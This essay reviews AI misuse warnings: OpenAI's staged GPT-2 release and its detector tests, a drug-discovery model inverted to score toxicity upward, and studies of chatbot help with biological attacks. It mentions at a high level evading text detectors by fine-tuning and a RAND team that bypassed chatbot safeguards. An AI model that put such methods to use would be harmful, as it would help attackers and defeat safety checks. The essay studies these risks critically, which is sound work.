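On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but declined to release the full version in case people misused it. Three of the announcement's seven authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had worked on the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, though the design had hardly changed. Given an opening sentence or two, it continued in the same style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it usually took a few tries to get a good passage. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do poorly on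 technical ones, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

The warning therefore rested on both a demonstration and a trend. Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that the team had seen performance jump as it made the model larger. When they looked at GPT-2, they were also thinking of the successors that somebody could build by scaling it up.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It had no timetable for further releases but promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May it settled on a *staged release*, which means publishing a model in steps, starting with smaller or weaker versions, while watching for misuse.

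| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Main argument for releasing this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 24% | Many groups could already train something as good |
| August | 774 million | 52% | OpenAI had seen useful applications and no attempts at misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Readers found the text barely more credible than the August model's |

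OpenAI originally counted the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so older accounts use those figures.

Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 under a legal agreement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises its terms. Partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block it, but only on safety grounds. Much of the evidence behind the later releases therefore came from OpenAI or from partners whose papers it could block. OpenAI did publish results that made GPT-2 look worse, including a study of extremist propaganda.

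### The stated reason and the headlines

OpenAI said it was holding back the larger versions because people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It gave no dates or probabilities. It called the decision an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

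The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in this announcement or in OpenAI's posts about the later versions. Journalists used it in headlines such as TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. A commentary carried by Zeus News noted a similar headline in *Wired* and called the results "interesting but not surprising". According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had not been sure whether the model was dangerous. They were also more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

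The headlines presented OpenAI's uncertainty as a finding, but OpenAI's actions gave them some basis. By withholding the model over "malicious applications", the company treated it as possibly too dangerous to release. OpenAI had also briefed selected journalists before the announcement, on condition that they all publish at the same time. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had got early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

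### Did readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. But a person had chosen the GPT-2 articles they read. In the version of the experiment that Solaiman and colleagues describe, GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations of a real article and the researchers kept the three or four most readable.

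This is a fair test of what a propagandist could do with staff to pick out the best drafts. It is weaker evidence about automation at scale, the danger OpenAI had warned about, because somebody still has to read every draft.

Kreps and McCain therefore ran another experiment in which no person selected the stories. Each version of GPT-2 wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest could easily have been due to chance.

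Many readers couldn't follow the logic of their story. One pointed out that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some thought they were reading fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it. Others noticed errors and explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. The experiment measured only each reader's immediate reaction to one story, so it cannot show whether such stories would change anyone's opinions or votes.

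OpenAI cited the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the full model in November. The full model added 0.19 points compared with the August release but 0.84 compared with what the public had in July, so the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Nobody had tested the smallest version or any text generator that predated GPT-2 in this way, so the total increase since February is unknown.

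### Extremist text

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) to make four versions: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. Each version then generated about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world.

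The versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that grouped the passages by topic could largely separate the four ideologies. The versions also made odd mistakes. The white supremacist one attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual targets, probably because one of its sources had set out arguments against Christianity to rebut them.

The Middlebury study showed that GPT-2 could be made to produce extremist propaganda, but not that extremist groups wanted such a tool, were short of writers, or would win more recruits with it. The team had planned but not yet carried out a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the fake texts from real ones.

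### Why 95% accuracy is too low

If websites could reliably recognise machine-written text, they could remove much of the harmful material, whichever model had produced it. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate in a test where people had written half the samples and the full GPT-2 model had written the other half. On a real website, people write nearly all the text, so a detector with that accuracy could wrongly flag a lot of human writing.

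Suppose a site receives a million posts, 1% of them written by a machine, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds:

| Accuracy | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

If 1% of texts were machine-written, about five out of six texts flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy would be the work of human writers. OpenAI therefore thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

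Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. A simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest version to 74% on the full model. An attacker could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. In another test, with a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy dropped to 76%. OpenAI published its best detector for other researchers, but acknowledged that attackers could use it to check whether their own text would evade detection.

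A detector that misses most machine-written text can still be useful if it almost never flags human writing by mistake. The Middlebury team found that Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, caught few of the passages from fine-tuned models but correctly classified nearly all the human-written ones, although the sample was small. If such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators have grounds for suspicion. They can then check metadata, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address. Large platforms already relied heavily on such signals to find human trolls, and more convincing machine-written text does not hide them.

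### Watching for misuse

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with few skills and little money, including the merely curious. The middle tier consists of competent programmers who could build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier consists of well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for governments.

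In the lower tiers, OpenAI found some people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but saw no code or documentation. They seemed to understand little about machine learning, and most of the discussion had died down by mid-May. The team attributed the discussion to the press coverage, so the warning itself had probably prompted some of the interest that OpenAI was monitoring.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was reasonable evidence that amateurs were not rushing to exploit the smaller models, since amateurs tend to ask for help and show off in public. Governments do neither, so it was almost no evidence about them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and mentioned without details that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

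Two other limits matter as much. OpenAI had not yet released the full model, so the forums could not show what people would do with it. And if websites cannot reliably recognise text generated by GPT-2, somebody could have been posting it all summer unnoticed.

### Publicity stunt or precaution?

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. In a post that Packt Hub reproduced, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told Clark, "What you are doing is opposite of open," and accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies.

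Hugh Zhang argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. He argued that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make its power widely known, and that open models do this better than research papers. Zhang also pointed out that the sample OpenAI showcased, a story about unicorns that spoke English, gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes make sense, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

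His argument depends on people applying what they know. The Cornell readers, who were better educated than the American public, often explained errors away, and they at least had a story to examine. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, was more concerned about fake crowds. His article in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, described how someone had flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Those comments were detectable because their wording was nearly identical. A language model could write each one differently, so a sceptical reader would have no particular comment to doubt.

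Zelikman expected others to copy GPT-2 within months, and admitted that the governments and companies that had the most to gain from it could build their own. He still thought withholding it was right, because it gave lawmakers time and let researchers practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was undecided about whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2, though he is sometimes counted among the company's defenders. "Frankly, I don't know," he wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that copying the model would take at least a couple of months and cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He valued the delay, and compared a release without warning to an attack on a software flaw that nobody has had a chance to fix. But a government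 that wants to influence an election could easily spend $100,000, which is a lot of money for a small organisation trying to defend against such interference.

### The students who copied it

Howard's cost estimate was about right. Two groups of students set out to reproduce the full model, and only one chose to publish.

Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in about a week. He intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) admitted that his version was much worse than the original. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where a lower score is better, it scored 109 against GPT-2's 8.6. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because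 releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published their replication of GPT-2 in August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to copy, an assumption their replication undercut. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at market prices, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. Cohen thought that withholding models hindered work on countermeasures more than it hindered copying, because the models themselves were the best tools for spotting machine-written text. The students had also rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased training data, and people were still downloading their version of the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later,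 AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI had therefore delayed a public model of this size by about six months. Withholding its own version achieved much less after August, and OpenAI wrote in November that it had continued partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Laboratories and Congress respond

Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington at first withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model that could both write and detect fake news. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, withheld its largest chatbot model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about as large as the GPT-2 model already available. OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and non-profits, on questions that researchers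 might ask before publishing.

Commentators were more favorable to the precedent than to the decision about GPT-2 itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might give later projects an alternative (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

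Clark later thought that the fanfare had backfired, and suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it. Nobody can test this. In 2019 he and his colleagues had counted Grover, and a model called CTRL from the software company Salesforce, as signs that other laboratories were being careful too. By 2024 he was listing the same two models, along with the Brown students' copy, as attempts to prove OpenAI wrong. The two models cannot be good evidence for both interpretations.

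Politicians noticed the issue mainly through video. In June 2019 Clark testified to the US House Intelligence Committee at a hearing on deepfakes, prompted partly by a doctored video of the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi. He also discussed machine-written text. The hearing did not lead Congress to restrict language models. In its February announcement, OpenAI had asked governments for something more modest than restrictions, which was to monitor how AI was spreading and improving. Five years later, this was the only recommendation from the announcement that Clark still firmly supported.

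### What happened to the predictions

All four misuses that OpenAI listed eventually happened. But Clark himself concluded that they mostly came much later, with much better models, and mattered less than he had expected. The full GPT-2 has been public since November 2019 without causing the harms that OpenAI feared, so withholding it for nine months probably prevented very little.

Clark thinks the team went wrong by imagining an "evil OpenAI", an attacker as skilled and well funded as itself. Very few such attackers exist. Misuse grew when ChatGPT and similar products let anyone generate text without technical knowledge. The team made this mistake in February, but by November Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, had written that easy interfaces could let unskilled people misuse language models, although they could not predict when. Clark also regrets making claims without experiments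 to support them. The team had tested fake news, for example, but not impersonation. The team could not have controlled the technology for long anyway, because by his rough estimate the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $50,000 to $250 in five years.

More recent evidence supports the prediction about the volume of disinformation better than the implied prediction about its effect. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a news site with ties to Russia before and after it began using an OpenAI model to write articles. The site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. These findings are close to what OpenAI described in 2019, but the study did not show that the site changed what the wider public believed.

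The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it had caught in April 2025. The share was 14% for emails that impersonate a colleague or manager to obtain money. These estimates depend on software that detects AI-written text, and they suggest that spammers have adopted AI. They don't show whether more people fall for spam, because they cover messages that a filter had already stopped.

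Propagandists seem to have trouble finding an audience on social media. In June 2025 OpenAI described ten malicious operations that had used its models. One, probably run from China, posted comments on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said these operations had not generally gained more engagement by using AI. Companies see only what happens on their own services and have some interest in reassuring the public, but the finding by Bengio and colleagues on manipulation suggests the same.

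Conversation with language models may prove more dangerous than the articles and posts that OpenAI worried about. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models could shift people's opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and a propagandist would first have to get strangers to talk to a model.

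Withholding one model's help still has limited effect when other models are available. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

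## The drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

In March 2022, four researchers warned that software for designing medicines could also design poisons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had set its own molecule generator to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours on an ordinary computer, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

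The company had never considered how its work might be misused until it was invited to speak on the subject at a conference. The invitation came in 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The conference is held every two years to discuss how new science might affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps to run it. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, devised the experiment for their talk. They then wrote a commentary for *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Ekins later reused the commentary's title and opening in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered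 Drug Discovery*.

The commentary gave no dates or probabilities. Its boldest claim was that an automated system able to design, make and test toxic chemicals was "within reach".

### How a tool for avoiding toxicity can seek it

Many promising drugs turn out to be harmful, and companies want to find this out before paying to make them. A molecule generator therefore combines a program that proposes molecules with others that score them. The scoring programs learn from published measurements which features of a molecule tend to go with useful effects or with harm. Normally a molecule loses points for predicted toxicity, but Ekins and Urbina changed the scoring so that it gained them.

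The scoring program already had some way of recognising dangerous molecules, because it needed one to steer away from them. It could therefore be used to seek them out without learning anything new, much as a ranking of restaurants by hygiene also shows which kitchens are dirtiest. A developer cannot simply remove this ability, because it makes the drug design safer. Every improvement in predicting toxicity helps both with designing safer drugs and with finding toxic molecules.

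The results included one of the most toxic nerve agents known and several other chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. This is decent evidence that the program could find real poisons. But the team had steered it towards molecules resembling that nerve agent, and finding a few known poisons is weak evidence of how many of the unfamiliar molecules would also be poisonous.

### From a prediction to a weapon

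The team did not make or test any of the molecules, or even use software to check whether they could be made. *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on Ekins's website, calls the work "incredibly preliminary".

The predicted toxicities are estimates, and there are reasons to distrust them. The commentary reported that the new molecules lay in an entirely different region of molecular property space from those used to train one of the toxicity models. It presented this as a striking result, but it also means that the model was extrapolating, which is where such models are least reliable. And a program that searches for molecules with extreme predicted toxicity will find some whose predictions are badly wrong along with some that really are highly toxic.

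False alarms also make up a larger share of the results when the target is rare, as they did with OpenAI's detector of machine-written text. If only 100 in a million molecules were truly as toxic as a nerve agent, and a program found 95 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, fewer than 1% of the molecules it flagged would be that toxic. Nobody knows how many of the 40,000 really were, because finding out would have meant making them.

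Somebody who wanted to use such a list would still have to find a molecule that can be made, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it without being caught or poisoned, and deliver it to the victims. The chemist Marc-Michael Blum gives two examples of failure at the later steps in his chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a set of briefings for the European Union. The Islamic State had considerable resources and produced a chemical agent, but the quality was poor and the group never used it with meaningful success. In Germany in 2018, a supporter of the group with no laboratory experience made small amounts of a plant toxin from instructions that contacts had sent him. Police arrested him before he could attack anyone, and Blum doubts that much of the toxin would have survived the method of attack he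 had planned.

### The chemists' objections

Blum had already replied to the commentary in June 2022, in the same journal, under the title "No chemical killer AI (yet)". He argued that existing chemical weapons are toxic enough and relatively easy to make, so developing a new one would probably waste an attacker's resources.

Chris von Csefalvay, a computational scientist, made a similar case in *A different shade of grey* (2022). He called the experiment "trivial genius", because anyone who had worked in the field knew that a program for reducing toxicity could be run in reverse. People had long been able to do this, he wrote, with little consequence as far as he could see. The models also could not reliably predict whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make, and a weapon needs properties besides toxicity. He thought, in effect, that the marginal risk was close to zero.

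Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She considered regulation premature until somebody showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon. Elana Fertig, a computational cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the software's speed could still shorten the process.

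In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the conference's organisers, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), called the experiment a wake-up call, but even they agreed with Blum that the known weapons were easier to make. They recalled that 3D printing had once caused similar alarm at their meetings, and that its capabilities had not developed as people feared. Invernizzi co-wrote both this article and the original commentary.

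Ekins and his colleagues answered the complaint that they had made none of the molecules by noting that their program had rediscovered a known nerve agent, which they regarded as both validation and a reason to stop. According to the post on Ekins's website, drug companies are under pressure to make and test what their software proposes, and a company without the same scruples might carry on. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed that once the team had shown a potential threat, it was obliged to stop. The four authors also published a follow-up in July, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022).

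This is a reasonable defence of stopping, and it shows why the evidence is limited, since nobody should do the experiment that would have settled the matter. But the defence doesn't answer Blum's main objection, that an attacker has little reason to want a new molecule at all.

In a later chapter, Blum still thought terrorists were unlikely to develop a new chemical, but he worried that AI could guide them through the practical work of using a known one, or help somebody get around export controls. He was also concerned about states, which can hide a weapons programme behind a seemingly ordinary drug company. If he is right, the 2022 experiment demonstrated one of the less likely ways AI would contribute to a chemical attack. As of January 2025, he knew of no real case of any such misuse and no public study designed to assess the risk.

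### Deciding what to publish

The authors left out details of their method from the start, and Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission. *Science* rejected it first. At *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the editor and reviewers saw more of the method than readers would, and asked for further cuts. The process took five months. The journal then released the commentary early by mistake, and the authors found out when blogs began to discuss it.

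Some people emailed the company to ask for the molecules, and it refused. The warning had attracted some of the interest it warned about, as happened with the forum users who discussed GPT-2 in 2019, though nothing suggests that the people who emailed meant harm.

Reporters were less careful than the commentary. The Verge's headline, preserved in Slashdot's *AI Suggests 40,000 New Possible Chemical Weapons In Just Six Hours*, included the word "possible" but described all 40,000 as new, although some were decades old. Vice dropped "possible" and wrote that the model had generated "40,000 chemical warfare agents entirely on its own". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also dropped it when it wrote in recommendations for US policy that the work showed AI systems could generate "thousands of novel chemical weapons". In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris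 Bassil, who was training as a doctor and cancer researcher, noted that AI had not produced miracle cures either, and for some of the same reasons.

The commentary recommended that its field adopt codes of conduct, ethics training for computing students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and controls on who could use the software. It cited OpenAI as an example of such controls. OpenAI had put GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, behind a waiting list and let customers use it only through the company's own service. Von Csefalvay replied that these controls would not impede a determined attacker, who could build an equivalent, while new rules might well hold back ordinary research. His point is hard to dismiss, because the commentary had stressed that similar software and data were free to download.

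### Did outsiders get a better hearing?

Governments quickly took an interest. Ekins lists a discussion with the White House's science office and National Security Council in March 2022, the month of publication. In June he spoke to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. A Pentagon agency sent an invitation in August, and the FBI telephoned at some point.

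The criticism also differed in tone from 2019, when researchers accused OpenAI of spreading fear to get attention. Von Csefalvay disliked the headlines about toxic molecules and the calls for regulation, but commended the authors for discussing the ethics of their work. People may have trusted this warning because the company had nothing to gain from it. The commentary said the subject could expose firms like theirs to "public shaming" and reduced investment, so in that respect the authors were arguing against their own interests.

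They did have some professional interest in the warning, though. Companies and government bodies contacted Ekins with proposals for collaboration, and the post explaining why they had published also mentioned that the company was keen to apply its AI in new areas. Lentzos and Invernizzi worked on arms control for a living. Some investors in the field were dismissive. Vijay Pande, who ran a healthcare and life sciences fund of more than $3 billion, wrote in 2023 that it is easy for molecules to be toxic, so an AI that designs such molecules "isn't anything new or scary". Blum called this misleading. He noted that states stockpiled fewer than ten chemical agents in significant quantities during the cold war, which suggests that an effective weapon may be as hard to design as an effective drug. This is a good answer to Pande, but it is also a reason to be less alarmed by a list of untested molecules.

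There are other possible explanations for the friendlier reception. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two weeks before the commentary appeared, and the post on Ekins's website says the commentary would probably have received less attention at another time. A Swiss government laboratory had asked for the work. A treaty already covered chemical weapons, and officials were responsible for following the science, whereas nobody had an equivalent responsibility for machine-written text. OpenAI had also annoyed researchers by withholding a model they wanted to use, while few chemists were waiting for the drug-discovery model. Besides, OpenAI had little trouble reaching politicians, since Jack Clark testified to Congress four months after the GPT-2 announcement.

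The reception differed, but the record doesn't show that the authors' motives were the reason. The warmer reception also didn't lead to more testing. Blum observed that later studies by AI companies and others concentrated on biological weapons, although attackers had used chemical ones far more often in recent years. In September 2024 OpenAI said it focused on biology because the barriers to entry were lowest there, a claim Blum considered "highly debateable and probably wrong".

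### What the chemical weapons organisation did

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which nearly every country has joined. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so it already covers new molecules made for that purpose. Detecting them would be harder, because much of the OPCW's routine checking relies on lists of known chemicals.

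In June 2022 the OPCW invited Ekins to speak at a workshop on AI in chemistry. Its larger steps came after the release of ChatGPT, so it is difficult to say how much his experiment influenced them. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group, lists a meeting with IBM, Google DeepMind and others in April 2024, and a German government conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction that June. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a global conference in Rabat. According to OPCW (2025), the discussions leading up to it focused on how AI could benefit the organisation's own work, though the conference also covered risks. A temporary group of experts began work in January 2025.

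The group's March 2026 report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the central point of the 2022 commentary, that tools for legitimate chemistry could help people design harmful chemicals faster and with less expertise. It focuses particularly on automated laboratories, which the commentary had predicted would connect design with production. These laboratories remain most common in advanced research, but commercial equipment is making them easier to operate, often remotely. An inspector who looks for trained chemists and a conventional laboratory might therefore miss an automated one.

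The experts recommended that the organisation keep watching these developments, learn to assess them itself, and develop warning signs of misuse to share with member states. Their main conclusions did not include the sort of access controls that Ekins and his colleagues had in mind. Most of the report covers beneficial uses, such as processing countries' declarations and training inspectors. The sections on misuse take up about ten of its roughly 75 pages of findings.

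Member states have shown a similar preference for the benefits. At a September 2026 workshop in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety, a Chinese vice minister offered to help develop shared AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to help poorer countries learn to use them, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). That October, Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. If Blum and the other critics were right that the old weapons are easier to use, halting that funding may matter more than anything governments have yet done about molecule generators.

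## Warnings that chatbots could help make biological weapons

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years chatbots might be able to help many more people make biological weapons. Unlike the GPT-2 announcement, which he had co-written, this warning included a timeframe, which ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. The chatbots of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from them, he saw a "substantial risk" that their successors would "fill in all the missing pieces" if developers did not put appropriate safeguards in place. Many more people would then have the technical ability to attempt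 a large-scale attack.

He was therefore forecasting only a risk that models would become able to help make biological weapons. He did not predict an attack or say how large a "substantial" risk was. A period without attacks would fit his forecast, whether because safeguards were strong or because nobody tried. The forecast would clearly have failed only if the models of mid-2026 still lacked the knowledge.

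The extrapolation multiplied three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. The combined factor was roughly 6 to 20 a year, or 180 to 8,000 over three years. That range is very wide, and Amodei also relied on tests because such trends don't predict particular abilities.

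### What the senators could check

Anthropic had spent six months testing its models with biosecurity experts. Amodei described the results only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. He said the officials and researchers who had already seen the results found them "disquieting". There are good reasons not to publish such results, but withholding them meant that the public had to take the most important evidence on trust.

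In *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and given general advice on how to obtain them.

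Neither project compared the chatbot with an internet search. OpenAI made this point the following January in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), writing that researchers had shown that models could provide such information, but not that models made it easier to get. Amodei had evidently thought about this, since he said the missing knowledge was not on Google. But in his statement he did not mention anyone attempting the same steps with only a search engine, so outsiders could not judge how much risk the chatbot added.

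Reuters reported the senators' reaction under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies with the most advanced AI systems to test whether people could use those systems to produce biological weapons, and to report the results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The first comparisons with the internet

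The first study with a comparison group came from RAND, an American research institute. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers and plan a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one of which was about a doomsday cult. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

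Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attacker with nothing to release cannot succeed, however good the logistics are.

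| Access | Teams | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and chatbot A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 4 | 2.96 |

Averaged across both chatbots, teams with access scored 0.22 points lower than teams without it. None of the plans was good enough to use. Chatbot A refused to answer so many questions that one team went back to Google. Chatbot B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

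RAND also tried three extra teams. Two knew little about either biology or chatbots, and they got two of the three lowest scores despite having a chatbot. The third was skilled at bypassing a chatbot's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But it succeeded mainly through careful reading of published research. The judges also scored its plan without the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the people on a team mattered more than whether they had a chatbot.

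OpenAI published its own trial the same month. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The biologists with access to GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. All participants had up to five hours to answer written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. Outside experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

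| Group | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The gains in completeness may partly reflect the length of chatbot answers, since people who copy from a long answer include more details than people who take their own notes. GPT-4 did not save time either. OpenAI also noticed that participants found detailed published information on dangerous pathogens more easily than the company had expected, which suggests that the internet itself poses more of a risk and that the chatbot adds less to it.

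### What "no significant difference" means

RAND's result had a *p*-value of 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points about 64% of the time. The *p*-value is not the probability that chatbots are useless.

The scores of the 12 teams in RAND's study give a 95% interval for the chatbot's effect that runs from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. An extra 0.8 points would have moved the average plan from the bottom third of the scale into the middle third, which some people would call a serious increase in risk. With so few teams, RAND could not determine whether the chatbot was useless or moderately useful.

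OpenAI's study also neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's warning. The biologists' gain of 0.88 points was not statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how large an effect would be dangerous, a problem that more participants would not have solved.

Published accounts of the findings sometimes left out this caution. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quoted RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. He thought this might overstate the results, because the teams had only written plans. In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and advised continued monitoring.

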